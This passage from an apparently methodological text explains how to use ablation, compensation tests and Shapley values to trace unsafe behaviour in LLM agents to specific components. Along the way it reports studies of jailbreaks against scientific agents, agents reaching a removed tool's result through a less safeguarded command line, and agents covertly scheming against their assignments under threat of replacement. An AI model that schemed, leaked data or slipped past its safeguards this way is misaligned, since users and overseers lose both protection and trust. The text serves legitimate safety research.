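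An investigator can measure this by controlling who sees the notes. In one condition, the planner receives them but the call that drafts emails does not. In another, only the drafting call receives them. If leaks are rare in the first condition and common in the second, the notes mostly reach the emails directly. (Other parts may also take over the removed component's work, which hides its effect.)

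### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers and game consoles, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game when removed.

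Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to claim the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game. A transistor can seem specific to one game because that game needs its operation to start and another does not. They also doubt that the results would generalise to other games.

This is a strong objection to using lesions to understand how a processor computes, but a weaker one to using them to find faults. Someone who only wants to stop Donkey Kong from running has still learned something true and useful. But the finding may not hold when the task changes, since a component that affects only leaks on today's test set could affect deletions on next month's work.

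Jonas and Kording suggest testing a narrower behaviour as a partial remedy. If the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, lesions might have revealed more about what each part does. "Leaking a price" also combines several operations: the assistant has to find the price, judge whether it is relevant and decide that the recipient may see it. An investigator could put the rival's price directly into the supplier request and remove the memory. If the assistant still emails the price, the memory had been supplying the information, and the poor judgement about recipients arises elsewhere.

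### How much the pattern can support

Davies defends double dissociations by lowering the standard that they have to meet. Teuber had called them "what is needed for conclusive proof", but Davies argues that neuropsychologists do not rely on a special rule that leads from a crossing to two modules. They infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and a crossing counts as evidence when it fits one explanation better than another. Bayes' theorem expresses this as follows:

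Pr(two | crossing) / Pr(one | crossing) = [Pr(crossing | two) / Pr(crossing | one)] × [Pr(two) / Pr(one)]

Here "two" means two separate mechanisms and "one" means a single shared mechanism. The first ratio on the right measures how much the crossing shifts the odds, and the second is the odds beforehand.

A study by Plunkett and Bandelow gives a rough idea of how often a single mechanism produces a double dissociation. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged 13,720 copies of it, removing a random 1 per cent of the connections from each. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept their regular verbs and lost their irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Davies notes that a fair comparison also needs the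 corresponding figure for a network with two routes.

Because the figure is so low, luck is a poor explanation for a crossing that an investigator predicted in advance. That reasoning doesn't apply when someone searches all 13,720 copies for a matching pair, because the copies contain one. Published patients are more like a pair found by searching, since striking cases attract attention. An investigator who removes ten components and measures ten behaviours can make 2,025 different two-by-two comparisons, so a crossing found by searching them needs a second test on new runs.

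Chater is more pessimistic and concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure. Each case must be judged on its own merits, together with other evidence. Davies would probably accept most of this. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) point out in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* that Shallice also preferred a looser claim than strict modularity. He held that two systems differ in function if one can work without the other, even if it works less well. An investigator of agents usually needs to know only whether this looser claim holds.

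### Easier cases than patients

Several of these objections are weaker when the damaged system is an agent. Teuber's original definition of a double dissociation required the two patients to have damage in different places, although later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped the requirement. Plunkett and Bandelow accept that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the lesions do not overlap. An investigator who disables an agent's memory and then its planner knows where both lesions are, and can read the code to see what the two components share. The components' names alone are not enough to show what they do, as the agent with 25 idle "cognitive" modules showed.

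The removals are also exact. In the neural network studies, each copy lost a random set of connections, so some copies had unusual symptoms. Here, every run without the assistant's memory lacks the same component, and the rates are averages over 300 such runs. The investigator can then restore the memory and check that both rates return to 30 per cent. If they don't, something besides the memory has changed.

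If an investigator makes two different removals on identical copies of an agent, earlier differences between the copies can't explain a double dissociation. Studies of patients lack this control. Some people who lose their knowledge of word meanings also misread irregular words such as "pint", while others read them normally. Plaut and colleagues suggest that these people differed before their injuries in how much they relied on meaning when they read. Coltheart calls this explanation circular and unfalsifiable because nobody tested the patients beforehand. With an agent, the investigator can test the full system before making each removal on a separate copy.

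Other objections apply to agents as much as to brains. A single quantity can still drive two unsafe behaviours in opposite directions, and each behaviour can still be a mixture of several operations. Even when a component is removed exactly, the remaining parts can still receive unusual inputs. The components of an agent also often share a language model, which is a problem specific to agents.

### Several roles on one model

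EvoTER has three roles. The Explorer collects records of attempted tasks, the Diagnoser turns them into new or revised skills, and the Validator tests whether the revisions help. Zhou and colleagues run all three on the same frozen model, with different inputs and tool permissions. The assistant's planner, its orchestrator and the part that reads retrieved notes could easily share a model in this way. Removing the planner would then remove its prompt and its model call, but the other two parts would still use the same weights.

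The table's double dissociation could therefore come from a single fault. Suppose the model tends to act on whatever is in its context. When it sees client notes, it copies them into emails, and when it sees a plan that says "clear out old files", it deletes them without asking. Removing the memory takes away the notes, and removing the planner takes away the instruction, so each ablation would stop one failure and leave the other, even though both have the same cause. Without the memory, the model would no longer leak notes, but it might leak the next confidential document it opened with the file tool.

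Running both roles on another model, with the same prompts, notes and tools, directly tests whether the original model contributes to both failures. If leaks and deletions both fall, it probably does. This comparison also completes a reversed association, so the same experiments can show that the two failures have separate triggers and a shared cause. Repairing the memory or planner would address one trigger, while a better model might reduce both failures.

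How much two roles on one model share a mechanism depends on how functions are arranged inside it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 per cent of neurons mattered most, replaced those neurons' activity with its values from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

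Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the second task came from the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent when it came from a different one. Language neurons were the most specific. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. Neurons for physical and social reasoning were less specific. Accuracy fell by 16.0 per cent within the domain and 4.1 per cent outside it for physical reasoning, and by 7.9 and 2.0 per cent for social reasoning. Replacing the neurons' activity with zeros or averages gave similar results.

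Roles that share a model may therefore use different mechanisms, which supports drawing some conclusions from double dissociations between roles. But Han and colleagues found divisions between kinds of problem, and an agent's roles aren't divided that way. A planner and an orchestrator that both read requests from staff and write instructions probably use many of the same neurons for language and social reasoning. The tasks were also short and required only the next piece of text, so the study can't show whether a model uses separate mechanisms for leaking and deleting during a long run.

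Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, started from the models' components instead. They set some or all of the weights in one matrix to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each, and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damaging the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, tended to affect fluency and the sounds of words. Vague or off-topic answers were more often the result of damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

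These differences were reliable but small. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 per cent of responses after attention damage and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward damage, and both produced much the same range of symptoms. Functions may therefore separate much more clearly between groups of neurons that researchers select for particular tasks than between components such as attention and feed-forward layers. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and measures.

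Roll and colleagues treat each set of symptoms as the result of a stress test rather than a description of what the damaged part normally does. Another reason for caution is that in a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage returned only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

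## When other parts take over the removed part's work

When a removal causes no symptoms, as with the single-layer damage to the 7-billion-parameter model, other parts may have taken over the removed part's work, which is called compensation. Suppose the office assistant's shared drive also holds a list of rivals' prices. Without its memory, the assistant could open the list and copy the same price into the same email, leaking it as often as before. The memory's measured effect would be zero, even if the memory had supplied the price every time the full system leaked it.

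*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an automated jailbreak method to send harmful requests to two scientific agents, STELLA and Biomni. The attacks succeeded much more often when GPT-5.5 or GPT-6-Luna ran inside either complete scaffold than when the model ran alone. Disabling selected components changed the success rate only slightly, and not in a consistent direction, so the ablations did not identify what in the scaffolds made the models less safe. The remaining components may have compensated for the disabled ones, or the cause may be spread over several components. With 50 requests per configuration, a modest effect would also be easy to miss.

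### Duplicates, replanning and adaptation

A duplicate that was already active can compensate for a removed part. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a desktop voice assistant with two safeguards against dangerous commands. Its prompt tells the language model never to plan actions such as deleting files, and a separate program rejects any plan that contains a banned word or an unlisted tool. The assistant kept refusing dangerous commands when Sinha disabled the language model, and in every other ablation. But no ablation disabled the separate program, so the results can't show whether the prompt's rules ever prevented anything.

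A backup can also stay idle until it is needed. When its language model is disabled, AnovaX falls back on fixed rules that match the wording of a request. These rules handled 8 of 13 request types but failed on paraphrases such as "fire up chrome" and on requests that needed a plan within a plan. The count is only a rough guide because Sinha checked the full system by hand on one example phrase per type. Still, an investigator who tested only common commands could conclude that the language model hardly mattered.

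Training can also build in a backup. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) trained an agent to handle alarms both with and without tools. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly when the tools were disabled, from 98.2 to 96.9 per cent, but its error rate rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent, which would matter if the errors were unsafe.

In other cases the agent changes its plan during the run to work around the missing part. In an example from *SING* (2026), an agent had to find the distance between two national parks. The Google Maps server was unavailable, so the agent switched to OpenStreetMap, and the language model calculated the distance itself without the usual code tool. Models differ in how readily they do this. When a tool broke in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro switched to the intended substitute more than 77 per cent of the time, while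 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45 per cent of the time. Removing the same part could therefore seem harmless with one model and damaging with another.

A substitute can also introduce a new fault. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, Gemini 3 Flash replaced a missing tool with an unsuitable one and reported that no payment schedule had been posted, although the substitute's data could not show whether one had been.

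Finally, a system that writes to its own memory can adapt over many runs. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, the framework Ash ran on, keeps its memory in text files that carry over between sessions. A workaround could persist in those files, as the link to the editable "constitution" did. If the assistant lost its planner and saved a checklist that had worked, later runs could follow the checklist, and the unsafe rate might gradually return to its old level. Restoring the planner would then not restore the original system, because the checklist would still be there. The audit documents this storage but did not test whether an agent adapts to a removal.

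### When coding agents lose their tools

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example of replanning. AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part in the exercise. In the cybersecurity part, two openly released models, E and F, tried to find hidden strings of text in 119 security puzzles. The testers removed either the tool for running Python or the tools for running Bash, a command-line language. Both languages stayed installed on the machine, and the prompt still listed the removed tools.

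Success fell slightly when either the Bash or the Python tools were removed, but neither removal had a statistically significant effect. The agents easily substituted one for the other by running Bash commands from Python scripts or starting Python from Bash. Without the Bash tools, Model F used the text editor nearly twice as often and Model E seven times as often. Model E coped less well with this removal than Model F.

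Token use rose sharply when the agents relied on substitutes. On the 79 easier puzzles, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F, which Seah and colleagues describe as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. The 120-fold figure is doubtful because it implies that Model F had used only about 3 million tokens in total before the removal. Around 4 per cent of its attempts reached a limit of at least 2.5 million tokens each, and two such attempts would exceed that total. Token use clearly rose, but some of the increase was probably wasted effort, since the agents sometimes called tools that had been removed.

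*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* removed more tools but rewrote the instructions to match the remaining tools. Four models worked with either a full tool set or a command line alone, on 500 software issues and 89 terminal tasks. The table shows how results changed from the full tool set to the command line alone.

| Model | Issues solved | Cost per issue | Terminal tasks solved | Cost per terminal task |
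|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

The smallest model could not compensate for the removed tools and kept trying to call them, which ended 66 per cent of its terminal runs. The largest did better without the special tools, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral's results depended on the task. On the software issues, 32.8 per cent of its command-line runs ended without editing a file, compared with 1.2 per cent with the full tool set. Each model attempted each task once per setting, and the smallest model's decline is the only statistically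 significant change on the terminal tasks.

Removing the special tools also removed some safeguards. The file tools blocked the agent from overwriting a file it had not read, and they checked Python code for errors after each edit. The command line did neither, so an agent can use it to do the same work with fewer safeguards. If the office assistant's file tool required confirmation before deleting anything, removing that tool but leaving a command line could increase unauthorised deletions.

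### Compensation in brains and language models

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when several structures can do the same job. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can still do after injuring one hand because either hand is enough. The paper distinguishes this from redundancy, which is inefficient use of what is available, such as lifting the cup with both hands when one would do.

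Degeneracy can make the combined effect of two injuries worse than the sum of their separate effects. Sajid and colleagues simulated a person repeating words and damaged two sets of connections in the simulation. Free energy, their measure of poor function, rose by 14.5 units after damage to one set, 1.0 after damage to the other and 18.1 after damage to both. Brains can also reorganise after an injury, so a patient tested months after a stroke may show a smaller deficit than one tested the next day.

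Language models show a similar effect, called self-repair. In the best-known early study, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the leading answer's lost score. McGrath and colleagues warned against treating a small ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

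Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, which are parts of a layer, from several families of models. Repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly between texts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from a normalisation step that automatically rescales the remaining signal, rather than from another part taking over the work.

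Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a known case of this compensation in the small model GPT-2. Three attention heads help the model choose "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct name's lead over the other name was 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part when each is tested separately in the intact model.

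Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active before the removal. They weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 as normal and 0 as removed, the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line:

contribution = *own* + *γ*λ

Here *own* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and *γ* measures how strongly the unit responds to it. If a backup switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 had a *γ* reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 units support the answer less as the signal grows and more as it weakens. The experiment covered true-or-false questions in four models, and the researchers selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood,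 so other tasks may show a different mix.

An agent system could also contain parts that offset each other. Suppose the assistant's orchestrator holds back more emails when the memory returns many client notes. Removing the memory would eliminate a source of leaks, but the orchestrator would then hold back fewer emails. The leak rate might hardly change, even though no other part had taken over the memory's work.

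### Tests for hidden contributions

Rising cost and heavier use of another tool are the easiest signs of compensation to check, but useless retries can also cause them. Woo and colleagues cite a test with faulty tools in which agents made three or more consecutive calls to the same tool in up to 22.2 per cent of trials. Some frameworks also retry failed calls automatically. A lower cost doesn't rule out compensation either. On the software issues, cost roughly halved for the largest Nemotron model, which found a more efficient route, and fell for the smallest, which often stopped early. It is more informative to check where the missing information came from, for example whether the assistant opened the price list before drafting the email.

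Another test removes the function instead of the named part. Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python completely, or blocking Bash commands launched from Python. For the assistant, the investigator could strip rivals' prices from notes, files and search results. If the leaks stop, they depended on access to the prices, but the test doesn't show which route the full system used. Removing this much can also disable the system, so the investigator needs to check that it still completes its task. STELLA, for instance, uses its code interpreter to produce its final answer, so the researchers had to leave the interpreter in place when they disabled the external tools.

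The timing of a removal can reveal replanning. In an early removal, the component is missing from the start. In a late removal, the investigator replays a run to just before the component would act and disables it there, which leaves the agent less time to find a substitute. Suppose the assistant with the price list leaks in 12 per cent of runs with its memory, 11 per cent without it from the start, and 5 per cent when the memory fails at the last moment. On the same tasks:

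leaks restored by replanning ≈ U(early removal) − U(late removal) = 11 − 5 = 6 percentage points

Removing a tool late in a run can miss a real source of the failure, because notes the tool returned earlier are still in the model's input. It can also exaggerate the tool's effect if the agent abandons the task when the tool suddenly stops working, so this test also needs the harmless-tool control, applied at the same step.

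To test for adaptation over many runs, the investigator removes the component from two copies of the system, lets one keep its memory between runs, and resets the other's memory after each run. If the unsafe rate moves back toward its original level only in the copy that keeps its memory, stored notes are probably responsible. The investigator also needs to run the same comparison with the component in place, because memory can change behaviour for unrelated reasons.

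Removing two suspected parts together is the most direct test for a duplicate. To choose the second part, Gong and colleagues rank the remaining parts by how much more their removal matters once the first is gone. In GPT-2, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best method based on the intact model scored 0.67. For the assistant, this test would mean removing the memory together with each of the other four components in turn, which adds four conditions to the single removals.

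A joint removal may reduce leaks only because it does more damage overall. Gong and colleagues checked for this by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40. The equivalent control for the assistant is to remove the memory together with an unrelated component that matters about as much to task success. One can also leave the suspected substitute running but hold it to its normal behaviour, for example by having the file tool return only what it returned in the original run. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads this way, the loss that the backups had been masking appeared. But in an agent, the old results may not fit the new requests, and the model may react to the mismatch.

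## When the cause lies in a combination of components

When one component backs up another, either can do the harm alone, so removing only one can hide its contribution. Two components can also be harmful only in combination. Telling these cases apart takes at least four conditions: both components present, only the first present, only the second present, and both absent. Statisticians call a design that covers every combination a factorial design.

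### Two assistants with opposite faults

Suppose the office assistant has a new tool that searches the shared drive, and rivals' prices appear both on the drive and in its memory. It leaks a price in 40 per cent of runs on tasks chosen to provoke leaks. The rate is 38 per cent without the memory, 37 per cent without the search tool and 2 per cent without either. The memory and the search tool are redundant sources, since either can supply the price.

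Another version of the assistant has a planner that often writes "clear out old files" and a file tool that deletes whatever the plan names. In 40 per cent of runs, a file the user wanted to keep goes missing. Removing the planner, the file tool or both lowers the rate to 2 per cent, which is how often files go missing for unrelated reasons. The two parts are jointly necessary, because the other losses happen only when the planner writes the instruction and the tool carries it out.

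The interaction between two components is:

interaction = U(both) − U(only the first) − U(only the second) + U(neither)

The interaction would be zero if the two effects added up. It is 40 − 37 − 38 + 2 = −33 percentage points for the memory and the search tool, and 40 − 2 − 2 + 2 = +38 points for the planner and the file tool.

Removing one component at a time can understate or overstate the harm in these cases. The memory's effect is 2 points and the search tool's is 3, so an investigator who tested them separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The planner and the file tool have effects of 38 points each, which add up to 76 when the total harm is only 38. A quick check is to remove all the suspected components at once and compare the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. If the sum is much too small, the components are probably redundant, and if it is much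 too large, they probably cause the harm only in combination. With three or more components, a matching sum is only weak evidence that they don't interact, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of a recommendation system that uses the same formula, notes that the size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. A run counts as one leak, however many sources contributed. If the memory and the search tool leaked independently, the full assistant would leak in about 60 per cent of runs, and the interaction would already be −13. The actual rate of 40 per cent is much lower, which suggests that the two sources leak on the same tasks.

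### One number for each component

When components interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. *SafeMind* (2025) added three safety modules, one at a time, to an agent that plans and carries out physical tasks. On risky instructions, the agent's safety score rose from 18.6 to 42.4 with the first module, 56.9 with the second and 58.1 with the third. The third module seems to have contributed only 1.2 points, but it might have contributed many more if it had been added first.

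The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a component's contribution over all possible orders. With *n* components there are *n*! orders, and the value of component *i* is:

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × the sum over all orders of [U(parts before *i*, plus *i*) − U(parts before *i*)]

The two redundant sources can be added in only two orders. If the memory is added first, it raises the leak rate from 2 to 37 per cent, a contribution of 35 points. If it is added second, it raises the rate from 38 to 40 per cent, a contribution of 2 points. Its Shapley value is the average, 18.5 points. The table gives all the results in percentage points.

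| Measure | Memory and search tool | Planner and file tool |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of removing each part alone | 2 and 3 | 38 and 38 |
| Effect of removing both | 38 | 38 |
| Shapley values | 18.5 and 19.5 | 19 and 19 |
| Interaction | −33 | +38 |

Interchangeable components have equal Shapley values, and a component that never changes the outcome has a value of zero. The values add up to the effect of removing all the components together, so no harm is counted twice or left out.

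The two assistants have almost the same Shapley values, but their faults need different repairs. The owner of the leaking assistant has to repair both the memory and the search tool, because repairing only one barely changes the leak rate. The owner of the other assistant can repair either the planner or the file tool, whichever is cheaper. Both the interaction and the four rates used to calculate it distinguish the two cases.

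### Lesions in yeast and worms

Biologists used Shapley values to analyse lesions well before anyone built agents from language models. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan et al., 2005) analysed five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. The study had survival rates for 21 of the 32 combinations of working and disabled genes, and predicted the rest with a statistical model. The model explained 79.6 per cent of the variation in tests on combinations left out of its fitting. One gene, RAD18, was essential to every important pathway, so in the study's simplified formula the other genes contributed nothing without it, which is the same pattern as the planner and the file tool.

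They also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in a worm and measured how well it found attractive chemicals. The ASE pair contributed most. The ASH pair had a negative value, so on average the worm did better without it. For three of the four chemicals analysed, the two pairs had a negative interaction because each suppressed the other's contribution. The values are less certain than those for yeast because the researchers had measured only 31 of the 256 combinations.

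Two parts can have a negative interaction without duplicating each other. The original assistant leaked in 12 per cent of runs, in 3 per cent without its memory, and in 20 per cent with a bare substitute for its orchestrator. Suppose it also leaks in 3 per cent of runs with both changes. The interaction is then 12 − 20 − 3 + 3 = −8 percentage points, even though the memory and the orchestrator do different jobs. It is negative because the orchestrator prevents leaks that come from the memory and has few to prevent when the memory is gone.

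### A harmless removal that contains a harmful one

Some faults appear only when an investigator removes parts at different scales. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Removing the loop from neuron 0 to itself did more harm than removing any other connection, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost no harm.

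Neuron 0 represented "no action". Neuron −4 tended to activate it, and the loop suppressed it. Without the loop, neuron 0 dominated and the player stopped acting. Also removing the connection from neuron −4 restored the score, because nothing then activated neuron 0. This is an artificial version of the Sprague effect in injured brains.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 randomly chosen orders. Neuron 0 ranked as the most influential, though it had seemed unimportant when removed alone, and the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative value. Double-dissociation studies can miss such effects too, since they usually remove one part at a time. The values did not explain the freezing, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the activity of the neurons that the values had singled out.

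### Stroke patients and a known answer

Methods of lesion analysis are hard to check on real patients because nobody knows the true function of each region. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, solved this by combining real injuries with invented functions. They mapped the brain damage of 581 stroke patients onto 41 regions and gave each patient a score that depended on one or two regions the researchers chose. They then compared two methods that consider each region separately with two that consider all regions together, one by estimating Shapley values and the other by using machine learning.

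When a single region determined the score and damage was all or nothing, the two single-region methods classified 33 and 48 per cent of regions correctly, while both multi-region methods classified all of them correctly. When either of two regions could perform the task alone, the single-region methods classified 39 and 47 per cent correctly, and the multi-region methods 93 and 98 per cent.

The multi-region methods did much worse when a function depended on how much of each region survived. For pairs of regions that worked together or backed each other up, their accuracy was 52 to 64 per cent, though the single-region methods reached at most 33 per cent. When two regions backed each other up, the share of credit the Shapley method gave to the wrong regions rose from 12 per cent without noise to 23 per cent with 10 per cent noise and 53 per cent with 50 per cent noise.

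These results probably overstate how much an investigator of agents would gain from multi-region methods. A stroke often damages neighbouring regions together because they share a blood supply, so the single-region methods wrongly implicated neighbours even when only one region mattered. An investigator of agents can avoid this problem by choosing which components to remove. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the multi-region methods in several ways and kept the most accurate version, which is possible only when the right answer is known.

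### Changing the model behind each role

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents by replacing the model behind a component instead of removing the component. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into four roles, planning, reasoning, action and reflection, which all run on the small model Llama 3 8B by default. It tests all 16 combinations of keeping the default or substituting another model in each role, then calculates each role's Shapley value from the success rates. Every role is always filled, so no combination fails just because a component is missing.

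The most important role depended on the task. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role raised success in theorem proving from 5.45 to 85.29 per cent, and the action role accounted for 66.0 of those 79.8 points. On operating-system tasks, the same change raised success by 59.8 points, of which 45.8 came from the reasoning role. A larger model could also lower success. With Llama 3 70B in every role, success in ordering tickets fell from 19.94 to 1.59 per cent, and the action role had a value of −27.5 points.

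Changing one role at a time can give a different impression from averaging that role's effect over combinations of the others. When Claude replaced only the planner on algebra problems, success fell from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent, but Claude's planning had a Shapley value of +3.8 points over all the mathematics problems. A test of planning alone would have made the new planner look useless or harmful, though the fall may be noise, since there were only 250 algebra problems.

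A CapaBench value compares two models in the same role and does not measure whether the system needs that role. It also depends on the default model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 as the default, pairs of test models kept their order 91.67 per cent of the time for reasoning but only 58.33 per cent for reflection, where chance would give 50. The benchmark measures task success, but the same design would work with an unsafe rate. If the assistant's planner, orchestrator and note reader share a model, it could show in which of these roles the model raises the unsafe rate.

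### All 32 subsets of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the most complete ablation of this kind, which tested every subset of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text in the prompt. For example, the memory block contained an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts, and the tool block provided commands for searching and submitting an answer.

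The main experiment tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one source. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Other experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested some or all of the combinations on four other models.

The table uses Liu's scores to compare each component's Shapley value with the effect of removing that component from the full system. A positive number means the component improved the answers.

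| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Loss when removed from the full system, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.068 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | 0.000 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.044 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.003 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use accounted for 70 per cent of the sum of the absolute values. Liu acknowledges that this share is probably inflated, because systems without the tool block had no command for submitting an answer. Planning was harmful on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.055 to −0.003. But removing it from the full system made almost no difference, so that test alone would have suggested that planning was harmless.

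Adding more components often made the answers worse. Over ten repeats on HotpotQA, the model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K, the best combination, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection, got 43 per cent of answers right. The full system got 24 per cent, and tool use alone got 22 per cent.

Model size also mattered. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 but raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The drop persisted over ten repeats, though it was smaller, while the gain comes from a single run. The extra components made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all components. An ablation result may therefore no longer hold after the agent's owner upgrades the model.

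### Simple sums and changing signs

Liu draws two seemingly conflicting conclusions from the HotpotQA scores. The first is that the components' effects are mostly additive. A formula that gives each component a fixed effect explained 91.6 per cent of the variation in the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair raised this to 93.7 per cent but made the formula worse at predicting combinations not used to fit it. Liu infers that "practitioners can assess component value independently".

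A component can also change from harmful to helpful depending on which others are present, so no general ranking of components is reliable. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when the system had only tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when the system also had planning and reflection. In 18 of the 20 largest cases in which a component was worth more in a larger system, its effect likewise changed from negative to positive.

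A simple sum can fit the scores so well mainly because of tool use. Whether a system uses tools accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation, because no system without tool use scored above 0.1. The separate effects of the other four components explain less than half of what remains. A formula can therefore fit the whole table well and still predict poorly which of those four components will help in a particular system.

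The changes of sign are also uncertain, since none of the 20 is individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain of 0.094 depends on a score of 0.254 from a single run. The same combination averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, close to the 0.160 that the system without structured reasoning scored in its one run. The loss of 0.068 also shrank, to 0.018. Much of this example may therefore be noise, and neither conclusion gives an investigator good reason to assume that two suspects do or don't interact. An investigator would need to run those combinations repeatedly to find out.

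### Combinations and unsafe behaviour

Liu measured answer accuracy, which could be unrelated to safety. No comparable study appears to have tested every subset of an agent's components and scored each result by whether the outcome was unsafe.

The closest factorial experiment varies the situation instead of the components. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks with opportunities to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue a goal that conflicts with the assignment. With no special incentive, the agents schemed in 21.71 to 31.93 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81 per cent in four of the five models, and adding pressure to the goal had little further effect. Scheming therefore doesn't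 seem to require both a goal and pressure, unlike the assistant's failure, which requires both the planner and the file tool.

The rates themselves may be too high. A language model judged the runs, and in a comparison with human labels it missed no scheming, but its accuracy and precision were both 83.03 per cent. These figures are possible together only if it labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including those that people considered innocent.

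Studies that disable safety components usually leave out the combinations needed to measure interactions. *LabGuard* (2026) tested the safety modules of a laboratory robot one at a time and then all together. The violation rate was 0.9 with the best single module, an action filter, and 0.6 with the full system. The paper attributes the result to the combination rather than any single module, but the filter did well alone, and without tests of pairs it is hard to tell whether the modules reinforce each other. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), which tested defences against attacks on language models, notes that measuring interactions among several defences would take a full factorial design.

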